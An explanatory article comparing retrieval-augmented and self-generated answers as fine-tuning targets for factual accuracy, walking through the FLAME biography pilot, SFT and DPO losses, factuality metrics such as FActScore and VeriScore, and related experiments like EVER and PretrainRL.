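# Retrieval-augmented versus self-generated answers as training targets for factual accuracy

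## What a training target is, and how factual accuracy is measured

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and it answers a question by using those probabilities to draw one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large set of documents, which gives it most of its factual knowledge. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of prompts and answers so that it responds helpfully to requests. The finished models still state falsehoods confidently, an error called hallucination. One way to reduce it is to choose the fine-tuning answers with accuracy in mind.

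A training target is an answer that fine-tuning makes more probable. To get accurate targets, a developer can put documents from Wikipedia or the web in a model's prompt and train on the answers it writes. These are retrieval-augmented targets. The developer can instead sample several answers, without documents, from the model being trained and keep the best ones. These are self-generated targets. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on retrieval-augmented targets produced a less accurate model than training on self-generated ones, even though the retrieval-augmented answers contained fewer errors. This raises the questions of why retrieved material does harm and whether training on a model's own answers makes it more accurate or only more cautious. To understand either question, the reader needs to know what the training formulas reward and what the accuracy scores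 count.

### Answering from memory and answering from documents

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named the task of answering with no documents in the prompt "closed-book question answering". The paper compares the model, which has only its parameters (the numerical weights set in training), to a student who must memorise everything before the exam. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google model with up to 11 billion parameters, on bare questions, and the largest versions did about as well as many systems that could search for the answer. They also reported that the model gives realistic-looking wrong answers when it is unsure, and that nothing in the training objective guarantees it will learn any particular fact.

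Retrieval-augmented generation is the open-book alternative. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) describes the original design. A retriever turns the question into a vector and searches an index of 21 million hundred-word pieces of Wikipedia for the passages whose vectors match it best. A second model, the generator, receives each passage joined to the question as one input and writes the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, this system answered 44.5% correctly, compared with 34.5% for closed-book T5, although its generator had 400 million parameters and T5 had 11 billion. In *NanoKnow* (2026), all the small nanochat models still answered far more accurately with a relevant passage in the prompt than without one, though the relative gain shrank as the models grew.

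Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the retrieved passages and $y$ the answer. The writer of a retrieval-augmented target draws $y$ from the distribution $\pi(y \mid x, z)$, but the model trained on that target has to produce the same $y$ from $x$ alone. Nothing in $y$ marks which words depended on the passages.

Suppose an invented biography contains the words "born in 1931". With the right passage in the prompt, a model might give the token "1931" a probability of 0.95. Without the passage, the same model might spread probability over several decades and give that year 0.02. If it never produces the year under repeated sampling, the birth year is unknown to the model. Lin and colleagues put ten Wikipedia passages before each request to generate their retrieval-augmented targets, then trained on the request and answer alone. They suspect that such supervision "contains information unknown to the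 LLM". A self-generated target is written without a retrieved passage, so it can still be false, but the model could already produce whatever it states unaided.

### What the two losses push up and down

Training adjusts the parameters so as to lower a number called the loss. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

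Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with those parameters. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts $x$ with their targets $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. $y_t$ is the target's $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The formula penalises the model for each target token to which it gave a low probability.

SFT therefore raises the probability of the exact text of the target. Since probabilities sum to one, it lowers the probability of the alternatives at each step, including other true continuations and an admission of ignorance. Tokens the model finds unlikely contribute most to the loss. A token with probability 0.95 adds about 0.05 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.95), while one with probability 0.02 adds about 3.9. In the invented biography, training therefore has the strongest effect on "1931", the word that the passage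 supplied. The model may learn the date, or it may learn a habit of supplying dates that it does not have. The loss does not distinguish between these outcomes because it has no term for truth.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses two answers to each prompt, a preferred one and a rejected one:

$$\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

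$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Each preference pair consists of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO began. The difference $\Delta_\theta(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more or less probable an answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over all the preference pairs. The developer chooses the positive number $\beta$, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

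Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on human preferences, which is to find the model that earns the most reward without straying far from the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly straying is penalized. The best such model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice, the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The constant cancels in that difference, so the expression inside the formula's outer logarithm is the probability that the current model implies for the judge's actual choice.

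Each step of DPO pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability. An invented pair of answers illustrates this, using natural log-probabilities for whole answers and $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lin and colleagues used.

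| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Change in each since the start | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as reference) | −120 | −110 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | −115 | −125 | +5 and −15 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Outcome B | −130 | −140 | −10 and −30 | 20 | 0.13 |

The preferred answer becomes about 150 times more probable in outcome A and about 22,000 times less probable in outcome B, but the loss is identical because the rejected answer's probability falls even further in B. The loss also doesn't depend on which answer is true. If the preferred text gave the right birth year and the rejected text a wrong one, swapping the years while keeping the log-probabilities would leave every figure in the table unchanged. Truth can affect training only through the choice of which answer to prefer, whether a person or a program makes it. Any feature on which the two texts differ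 can help widen the margin, so if the preferred answers are regularly longer or contain more dates, DPO can train the model to write longer answers with more dates.

### Whose text the model trains on

In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained. On-policy text is sampled from the current version of that model. Off-policy text comes from any other source, such as a person or an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy) of the same model. A retrieval-augmented answer is also off-policy, even when the same weights generated it, because the passages in the prompt changed the distribution it was sampled from.

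Self-generated answers are harder to classify as on-policy or off-policy. In the standard DPO recipe, the developer samples pairs from the reference model, has someone label them and then trains on that fixed collection. The answers match the model at the first step, but the match weakens as the weights change. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes the preference training in *FLAME* as off-policy, although the model wrote the answers itself. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction more loosely and counts self-generated responses as on-policy. The stricter usage is more useful because it separates who wrote an answer from how much the model has changed since. Online reinforcement learning avoids most of this mismatch by sampling new answers from the current model throughout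 training. DPO on preference pairs from another source has a mismatch from the start, which Rafailov and colleagues suggest reducing by first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers.

### How a long answer gets a score

A biography of a few paragraphs can contain dozens of facts, some true and some false, so a single verdict on the whole is of little use. Judging each sentence is still too coarse. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. Usually, a factuality judge, typically a language model with a search tool, splits the answer into short claims, looks up evidence for each one and decides whether the evidence supports it. Factual precision is the fraction of claims that are supported.

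Suppose the request is for a biography of an obscure botanist, and the judge extracts 12 claims from the answer. "She was born in Trieste in 1931" yields two of them, a place and a year. The evidence supports 7 of the 12, so precision is 7/12, or 58%. Now a developer fine-tunes the model, and the precision goes up. That could have happened in very different ways:

| Answer | Claims | Supported (detail) | Unsupported | Precision |
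|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| After training, shorter | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| After training, more often right | 12 | 10 | 2 | 83% |

The four-claim answer ranks first on precision, even though its reader learns fewer true things about the botanist than a reader of the original. We therefore need a second figure, detail, which is the number of supported claims. Chen and colleagues define detail this way rather than by length because a model can lengthen an answer with invented claims. Together, the two figures show that the model in the middle row has become more cautious and the one in the bottom row more accurate.

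Min and colleagues found that precision falls towards the end of an answer, so a model that stops early tends to score better without having learned anything. The most extreme case is in Amatya and colleagues' comparison of five training methods, where training taught one model to reply in a few words. That model had the highest precision on biographies, 37% against 35% for the untrained model, but it averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

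FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues, measures precision, the share of an answer's short factual statements that a chosen source supports. Min and colleagues use Wikipedia, so a true claim missing from Wikipedia counts against the model. The score excludes requests that the model declines to answer. The full version also penalises answers with fewer than ten claims, but Lin and colleagues omit that penalty and report the numbers of correct and erroneous facts alongside the score.

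VeriScore, from Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, extracts only claims that one could in principle check, skips advice and opinion, and looks for evidence with Google Search. It has two verdicts, supported and unsupported, and "unsupported" rarely means "refuted": of 320 claims that human annotators examined, the search results contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. VeriScore also folds detail into the final score. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$,

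$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

$R_K$ approximates recall, the share of what the answer should have contained, and $K$ is the number of supported claims needed for a full recall score. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims across all the models' answers in a given domain. At $K = 10$, the botanist's three biographies score 0.64, 0.57 and 0.91, so the shorter one ranks last. At $K = 4$, it scores 1, the highest of the three. A combined score therefore depends partly on a decision about how much an answer should contain, so the separate counts are safer to read.

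Short-answer tests avoid the splitting. OpenAI's SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), has 4,326 questions with one indisputable answer each, and a grader marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions for closed-book use. Here too a single percentage can mislead, because which model is more accurate depends on whether declining counts as a failure. In the original results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But GPT-4o attempted nearly every question, while Claude declined about a third. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%. The 2024 paper leaves open whether a model that does well on short questions will also do well on long answers full of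 facts.

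## The experiment that compared the two kinds of target directly

Lin and colleagues ran the comparison as a pilot study before they designed the larger training method for which their paper, *FLAME*, is named. They began by assuming that a model needs training answers more accurate than its own, and they used retrieval to get them. They chose biographies as the task because accuracy is nearly all that matters in a biography, and because Wikipedia has enough information about public figures for a program to check the claims.

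### How Lin and colleagues built the targets

Lin and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The model was pre-trained but had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They chose 500 people as biography subjects for training and another 183 for testing, spread evenly over nationalities, professions and degrees of fame. Every request was "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name.

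A pre-trained model continues text and isn't trained to answer requests, so its prompt needs a few examples of what to write. Lin and colleagues picked 5 of the 500 training people at random and had Llama-2-Chat 70B, a much larger model that Meta had already trained as an assistant, write a biography of each. With those five examples in its prompt, the 7B model wrote 10 biographies of each of the other 495 people, choosing words with some randomness so that the ten would differ, for a total of 4,950 self-generated targets.

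For the retrieval-augmented targets, the same 7B model wrote another ten biographies per person, this time with Wikipedia passages in its prompt. A retriever found 20 candidate passages in a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia, a second model re-ranked them, and the top ten went before the request. Each demonstration included only its best passage.

In both conditions, SFT used all ten biographies of each person, without selecting for accuracy. DPO needs pairs, which Lin and colleagues built differently in the two conditions.

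In the self-generated condition, Lin and colleagues scored all 4,950 of the model's own biographies with FActScore, which measures precision against Wikipedia. The ten biographies of each person make 45 possible pairs, for a maximum of 22,275 in all. In each pair, the biography with the higher score became the preferred answer and the other the rejected one, and they discarded ties. If there are no ties, the best of a person's ten biographies is preferred in nine pairs and the worst is rejected in nine. The fifth best is preferred five times and rejected four times, so the training pushes it in both directions.

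Lin and colleagues used no score in the retrieval-augmented condition. They always treated the biography written with passages as the preferred answer and the one written without them as the rejected answer. They do not explain how they matched the two sets. Ten biographies of each kind would allow up to 100 pairs per person.

### What the trained models wrote

After training, each model wrote biographies of the 183 test people with no passages in its prompt. The table gives the averages per biography. "Unsupported" claims are those the paper counts as errors, and the last column is the sum of the previous two. The figures are the same in the May 2024 preprint and the NeurIPS version published later that year.

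| Model | Training target | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 | 36.4 |
| Base model with passages in the prompt | None | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 34.5 |
| SFT | Self-generated | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 | 35.2 |
| SFT | Retrieval-augmented | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 | 37.2 |
| DPO | Self-generated, higher score preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 | 36.1 |
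| DPO | Retrieval-augmented preferred over self-generated | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 | 47.6 |

With retrieved passages in its context, the model made four more supported claims per biography and six fewer unsupported ones. This advantage did not carry over to the two models trained on such biographies. Both scored below the base model, and the DPO model scored less than half as high as the model that wrote its preferred answers.

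Even with ten passages in the prompt, though, Wikipedia supported only 55% of the base model's claims, compared with 39% without passages. A developer today would hardly accept either set of outputs as reference answers. The demonstrations may partly explain the low accuracy. If both conditions used the same five biographies, as the description suggests, then each demonstration showed the model a single passage followed by a biography that another model had written without that passage. This would have encouraged the model to go beyond the passages.

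The base model's scores of 39.1 and 55.4 also describe its answers about the test people. Lin and colleagues scored the self-generated training biographies to rank them, but they report no average for either set of targets. Because the training and test people came from the same kind of sample, the base model's scores are the best available estimates of the targets' accuracy.

### A small gap after supervised fine-tuning

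After SFT, the model trained on retrieval-augmented biographies scored 2.2 points lower than the one trained on self-generated biographies. The two models made almost the same number of supported claims (13.5 and 13.4), so the whole gap comes from the roughly two additional unsupported claims per biography made by the retrieval-trained model. Training on true facts from the retrieved passages did not help the model state more true facts about other people. This is expected, because the test people were not in the training set and a fact about one botanist doesn't help the model write about another. But a manner of writing, such as how many dates and places a biography contains, can carry over from one person to the next.

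The introduction of *FLAME* describes the model trained on retrieval-augmented answers as "significantly less factual", but Lin and colleagues give no confidence interval or statistical test for the pilot. As a rough check, suppose that each biography has 36 claims, each with an independent 37% chance of being supported. The score of a single biography would then have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the difference between two models, averaged over 183 people, would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. On those assumptions, the 2.2-point difference is 2.6 standard errors, which is probably not due to chance.

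But claims in a biography are not independent, because a model that mistakes a footballer for an actor will get the career, the films and the awards wrong. If this dependence doubles the variation, the gap shrinks to 1.3 standard errors, and chance could easily produce it. The factuality judge also adds noise. When Amatya and colleagues evaluated one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts, with a related measure, the two results differed by 1.5 points. These figures also leave out the variation between training runs, which only repeated training could reveal.

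The self-generated condition gives a hint about the size of such effects. Its targets came from the base model, so a model that imitated them perfectly would score about 39.1, the base model's score with demonstrations in its prompt. The fine-tuned model scored 37.9 and made one fewer supported claim per biography. Retrieved facts can't explain this 1.2-point drop, which is more than half of the gap between the two SFT models. The drop could have come from the loss of the demonstrations, the fine-tuning itself or noise.

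The SFT half of the pilot is therefore weak evidence that retrieval-augmented targets do harm and no evidence that self-generated targets help. Lin and colleagues conclude that training on a model's own generations appears to be "crucial for factual alignment" in both SFT and DPO, but for SFT their table only supports the claim that it did less damage than training on retrieval-augmented targets. They didn't try SFT on the best of the model's own biographies, which would have been the natural counterpart to the selection in the DPO condition.

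### A large gap after preference optimisation

After DPO, the two models were 18.1 points apart (41.6 against 23.5). Scoring noise can't reasonably explain a gap that large, but a single training run could have gone unusually badly.

Some of the gap may have existed before DPO. Lin and colleagues compare each DPO model with the SFT model trained on the same kind of target, which they call its "SFT counterpart". This suggests that each DPO run began from its counterpart, though they don't state this explicitly for the pilot. If so, the retrieval-augmented run started 2.2 points behind the self-generated run, and its score then fell by 12.2 points while the self-generated run's score rose by 3.7.

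The claim counts are more informative than the scores. In the self-generated run, supported claims rose from 13.4 to 15.4 and unsupported claims fell from 21.8 to 20.7, so in this experiment the model did not get its better score by writing less. It made 1.0 more supported claim and 1.3 fewer unsupported claims than the base model, a modest gain for a model trained and tested with the same measure.

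In the retrieval-augmented run, supported claims per biography fell slightly, from 13.5 to 12.7, while unsupported claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9. Each biography therefore had about ten more claims on average, and unsupported claims accounted for the whole increase. This is surprising because the base model had made slightly fewer claims with passages than without them (34.5 against 36.4). If the training biographies followed the same pattern, the preferred answers had no more claims than the rejected ones, yet the trained model made far more than either, so it had not learned to imitate the preferred answers. This can happen under the DPO loss if both answers become less likely and some other kind of text becomes more likely, as in outcome B of the earlier example. That may have happened in the pilot, but Lin and colleagues do not report the probabilities needed to check.

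The two DPO conditions differ in several ways besides the source of the preferred answers, so the source may not account for all 18 points.

The two conditions differed in the contrast within each pair. In the self-generated condition, both biographies came from the same model with the same prompt, so they were alike in style and differed mainly in which facts they got right. In the retrieval-augmented condition, the ten Wikipedia passages also introduced other differences, such as in phrasing, the order of events and the choice of details. Writing more like an encyclopaedia may therefore have been the easiest way to widen the margin, and that takes no knowledge of the person.

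The two conditions also differed in which answers the model was trained to avoid. In the self-generated condition, the model wrote both answers in each pair, and most biographies were preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. In the retrieval-augmented condition, the model's own biography was always the rejected answer, so training made its usual way of writing biographies less likely as a whole, including the parts that were true.

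The two conditions also differed in how the preferred biographies were selected. In the self-generated condition they were chosen by FActScore, which was also the final test, while the retrieval-augmented condition had no such filter. Biographies written with passages were more accurate on average, but with averages of 55% and 39%, some written from memory must have been more accurate than those written with passages about the same person. In those cases, DPO trained the model to prefer the less accurate biography. The paper does not report how often this occurred.

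Because FActScore checks answers against Wikipedia, the training signal in the successful condition also depended on retrieval. That condition used Wikipedia to choose which of the model's own answers to keep, whereas the other DPO condition took the wording of its answers from Wikipedia.

A developer could avoid these differences by pooling ten self-generated and ten retrieval-augmented biographies of the same person, scoring all twenty, and sorting the resulting pairs by where each answer came from. Pairs of two retrieval-augmented biographies, with the higher-scoring one preferred, would be especially useful because they would keep the passage-supplied facts in the preferred answer but remove the contrast between sources. If precision still collapsed, the likely cause would be those facts, but if it held up, the cause would be the contrast between sources.

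### The explanation that Lin and colleagues offer

Lin and colleagues say unknown facts are the "likely" reason for the harm, but they did not test this. A test would have required them to identify which claims in the targets the 7B model could already produce without passages, then vary the share of the other claims while keeping everything else the same.

The SFT and DPO results together suggest that the explanation is incomplete. Both kinds of training used biographies written with retrieved passages as targets, so the targets contained much the same unknown facts. SFT lowered the score by about 2 points, and the score fell by another 12 only when Lin and colleagues added a rejected answer from the model itself. The pilot is consistent with two possible reasons for the larger drop. DPO may worsen the same problem, because it can keep widening the margin between the preferred and rejected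 answers after SFT would have settled on imitating the target. The contrast between the two sources may also be harmful in itself.

### What the pilot leaves out

The direct comparison used one small model, one type of request and, as far as the paper reports, one training run per condition. Lin and colleagues went on to a 70B model and general instructions, but there they compared the model's own answers with human-written ones and dropped the retrieval-augmented condition. *FLAME* therefore doesn't show whether training on retrieval-augmented answers would harm factual accuracy as much in a larger model, which knows more of what the passages contain.

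Biographies are also an unusually hard test, because a biography of an obscure person consists of details that cannot be worked out from general knowledge, such as dates, schools and the names of relatives. In an explanation of how vaccines work, a retrieved passage would more often confirm facts the model already gets right. The people in the pilot ranged from famous to obscure, but Lin and colleagues report only averages. If they had broken the results down by fame, a gap that grew with obscurity would have supported their explanation.

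For a developer, the pilot's most important omission is that it did not filter the retrieval-augmented answers. Nearly half of their claims were unsupported, so they were not accurate targets. The pilot shows the effect of using targets from a weak writer with passages, but it did not test answers from a strong writer or only those retrieval-augmented biographies that a factuality judge had scored highly.

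### Later experiments

As of October 2026, no one is known to have rerun the pilot. Lin and colleagues released neither their code nor the answers they trained on. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced *FLAME* that month, they rebuilt the 70B method but not the 7B comparison. Two other experiments are similar to the pilot, but neither includes retrieval-augmented targets.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 3,468 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of volunteer-written conversations. One version learned from the human-written answers. For another, they followed *FLAME* and replaced the answers to knowledge-seeking prompts with the base model's own. For a further version, they checked each claim in the model's own answers against Wikipedia and had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the answers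 using only the supported claims. To make up for the lost claims, they had the base model expand its answers before the check.

They tested all three on 500 biographies and on WildHalu, a set of 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The table shows the share of claims that were supported and the total number of supported claims for each set.

| SFT target | WildHalu: share supported | WildHalu: supported claims | Biographies: share supported | Biographies: supported claims |
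|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 76.6% | 8,059 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| Self-generated | 73.0% | 7,882 | 34.0% | 5,066 |
| Self-generated, checked and rewritten | 80.1% | 7,842 | 42.3% | 3,663 |

The plain self-generated targets did slightly worse than the human-written answers on both tests, even though human-written answers, like retrieval-augmented ones, could contain facts that the model does not know. This suggests that avoiding such facts is not enough to make self-generated targets better. Becker and colleagues point to the model's own errors as a reason, because training on unchecked answers can reinforce the false claims in them. The result agrees with the SFT half of the pilot, where unfiltered self-generated targets also failed to improve on the starting point.

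The model trained on checked answers did better, but its biographies were less detailed. They contained 28% fewer supported claims than those from the model trained on human-written answers, and roughly 44% fewer unsupported ones. On WildHalu the loss of detail was under 3%. These are again single comparisons on a small model, and Becker and colleagues report significance tests only against a fourth method of their own, not between these three.

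The other experiment uses a larger, more knowledgeable model in place of retrieved passages. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its own answers to short questions with the same model trained on a 13-billion-parameter model's answers. In both training sets, "I don't know" replaced the wrong answers. After two training passes over its own answers, the 7B model answered 7,019 test questions correctly and 1,072 wrongly, and replied "I don't know" to 9,433.

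Training the smaller model on the larger model's answers led to significantly more wrong answers, but also to more correct ones and fewer "I don't know" responses. The larger model had made fewer mistakes, so its training set contained fewer examples of "I don't know". The paper gives this as the most likely reason the smaller model answered more often. Part of the rise in errors may therefore come from how often the targets declined to answer, rather than from unfamiliar facts in them. In Lin and colleagues' biography pilot, by contrast, the model trained on better-informed text produced more false claims but no more true ones.

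## The case for training on retrieval-augmented answers

The main argument for retrieval-augmented targets is that choosing among a model's own answers, however good the factuality judge, cannot add a fact that none of them contains. If the model gives the correct birth year a probability of 0.02, the year will appear in at least one of ten sampled biographies about 18% of the time. At a probability of 0.001, it will appear about 1% of the time. A model with the right passage in its prompt can copy the year from it.

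Retrieval also makes the targets more accurate, possibly by much more than the *FLAME* pilot suggests. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) gave retrieved evidence to Llama 2 7B Chat, and the model's FActScore on biographies rose from 36.8 to 79.4. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 92.7 with such evidence. The retrieval-augmented biographies in the pilot were probably much less accurate than those a developer could train on, with a score of about 55.

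Training on such answers also moves retrieval from the user's request to the developer's preparation of the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo took between 115 and 196 seconds per biography in the three versions of the checking procedure that Kang and colleagues timed. A developer who trains on the results runs the procedure once per training example. The trained model then answers in one pass, even on a device with no search index.

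This kind of transfer has a precedent. *Post-training an LLM for RAG?* (Finlayson, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) points to earlier work that trained a model on answers it had written under a special prompt, such as one asking for step-by-step reasoning, until it behaved the same way without the prompt. A retrieved passage could serve as that prompt. But unlike an instruction to reason step by step, the facts in a passage usually don't help with other questions.

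Training on retrieval-augmented answers could help a closed-book model memorise the facts in those answers, or it could teach the model to write more accurately about people the answers don't cover. Different experiments provide evidence about each effect.

### Training on drafts that retrieval has corrected

EVER, a method from Kang and colleagues, corrects a draft one sentence at a time. The model writes a sentence and lists the items in it that could be wrong, such as dates, jobs and places. It turns each item into a yes-or-no question ("Is Shin Jea-hwan an artistic gymnast?") and uses retrieved evidence to answer "true", "false" or "not enough information". If the evidence contradicts an item, the model corrects it. If there isn't enough evidence, the model rewrites the whole sentence. It makes these changes before writing the next sentence, so that an early mistake doesn't lead to more.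 A sentence that still lacks support gets a "not sure" label.

Kang and colleagues then used the corrected biographies as preferred answers in DPO. They paired each one with 20 rejected biographies of the same person, written without evidence. This produced 10,000 pairs, which implies about 500 people. They tested the trained models on the 183 people in Min and colleagues' benchmark.

They also trained two models for comparison. One used uncorrected biographies written with retrieved passages as the preferred answers. The other used FactTune, which builds its pairs in the same way as the self-generated condition in the *FLAME* pilot. Together, the two setups are close to the DPO half of that pilot, which appeared about six months later.

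The middle column of the table gives the untrained model's score on the people in the test set when it used the same procedure at answer time. If the same model wrote the preferred answers, which the paper does not state, this score is the best available estimate of their accuracy.

| Preferred answers | Score of the procedure itself | FActScore after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 36.8 | – |
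| Higher-scoring of the model's own samples (FactTune) | – | 45.4 |
| Draft corrected from the model's own memory | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| Written with retrieved passages | 79.4 | 50.2 |
| Draft corrected with retrieved evidence | 76.9 | 52.8 |
| Written with passages, then corrected with evidence | 86.4 | 53.9 |

Kang and colleagues don't explicitly say that the trained models answered without documents, but we can infer this from the scores, since the untrained model reaches 79.4 with documents. If so, models trained on retrieval-augmented answers beat those trained on self-generated ones by 4.8 points when answering without documents. In the pilot, retrieval-augmented targets scored 23.5, which was 18 points below self-generated ones.

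Several differences between the experiments could explain the reversal. The retrieval-augmented answers in *EVER* were probably far more accurate. Kang and colleagues also started from a chat model, while Lin and colleagues started from a base model that took its style from examples in the prompt. The chat model already had a settled way of answering, so it may have written in much the same style with and without passages, which would leave DPO fewer stylistic differences to exploit.

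However, Kang and colleagues report only the score and not the numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so the model may simply have learned to write less. Nor do they report whether the "not sure" labels remained in the training text, where they could have taught the model to hedge.

The table also shows that most of the benefit disappeared without the documents. Putting retrieved passages in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 43 points, while training on answers written with passages raised the closed-book score by only 13. If the test people were separate from the 500 training subjects, as is usual, those 13 points are unlikely to come from memorised facts. The model more likely learned which kinds of claim to make and which to leave out.

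Correcting a draft worked slightly better than writing with passages from the start (52.8 against 50.2), although the corrected drafts were probably no more accurate. This would make sense if the corrected drafts stayed closer to the model's usual wording. But the difference was only 2.6 points on 183 biographies, with one reported result per condition, so it could be noise.

Later work has mostly developed methods for correcting answers rather than for training on the corrected text. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a critic model comments on a finished answer and a refining model rewrites it. *CheckRLM* (2026) uses DPO, but to train the model that finds and corrects factual claims during another model's reasoning. Both systems make corrections while answering, so the user still has to wait for them. The closest later work on training is Becker and colleagues' experiment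 with checked and rewritten answers. They did not replace the deleted claims with retrieved facts, which may explain why their model's biographies lost detail.

### Teaching the model particular facts

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested the other possible benefit, that a model can memorise facts it would otherwise almost never produce. They took true answers from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Paris, capital of, France). Each training example pairs a short question with the database's answer as the preferred text.

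They attribute factual errors to unequal repetition in the pre-training text. Suppose the text contains "Brand A shoes are red" a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". The model can lower its loss by linking "shoes are" to "red" and largely ignoring the brand. It learns $P(\text{object} \mid \text{relation})$, but the question requires $P(\text{object} \mid \text{subject, relation})$. The model then gives the popular answer instead of the right one for every obscure brand.

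Liu and colleagues find these popular wrong answers with beam search, which extends the most probable partial answers at each step and returns a ranked list. For each category of question, such as "Who was the composer of …?", they run it on 1,000 questions and keep the 20 most frequent answers. They then draw five of those 20 at random as the rejected answers for each training question. The rejected answers are therefore typical errors for that kind of question, but not always the errors the model would make on that particular one.

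The paper's slogan is "debiasing then learning": training lowers the probability of the falsehood and then raises that of the truth. This describes the reasoning and not a schedule, because the loss adds the two parts together and every training step applies both:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}}$ ("CT" stands for continued training) is the ordinary next-token prediction loss on the question followed by its true answer. The developer chooses the weight $\alpha$. The developer first collects the model's frequent answers, then builds the pairs, and then trains for one pass on the combined loss. Liu and colleagues do this to base models, before any instruction tuning.

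The added term directly raises the probability of the true answer, which DPO alone does not guarantee, as outcome B in the earlier example showed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two question sets. The first is PopQA, which has about 12,500 questions, mostly about obscure subjects, and the second has about 16,000 questions from Wikidata.

| Model and test | Untrained | DPO alone | Continued training alone | Both |
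|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, PopQA | 13.1 | 9.7 | 30.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, PopQA | 16.3 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, PopQA | 23.7 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, Wikidata | 20.7 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, Wikidata | 24.0 | 38.5 | 31.5 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wikidata | 27.6 | 54.4 | 53.2 | 64.7 |

The combination did best in every row. DPO alone made all three models worse on PopQA, even though the preferred answers were true. If the *FLAME* pilot failed because both answers in each pair became less probable, a similar added term might have prevented some of the damage.

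These results are good evidence that selecting from a model's own samples can improve accuracy only so far. For the question "What is Yungay the capital of?", the correct answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th in a list of 50, with a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-33}$. No practical number of samples would have included it. Larger models also gained more, with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 rising from 19.4% to 63.4% on PopQA.

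But the models appear to have been memorising the test. Liu and colleagues repeated the PopQA questions three times in training, report accuracy on PopQA, and describe no held-out questions. This is a fair test of whether training can store a fact, but it does not measure whether the trained model makes more or fewer false claims about subjects outside the training set, where the pilot found harm. The targets were also a few words long, so preferred and rejected answers differed in almost nothing except the fact.

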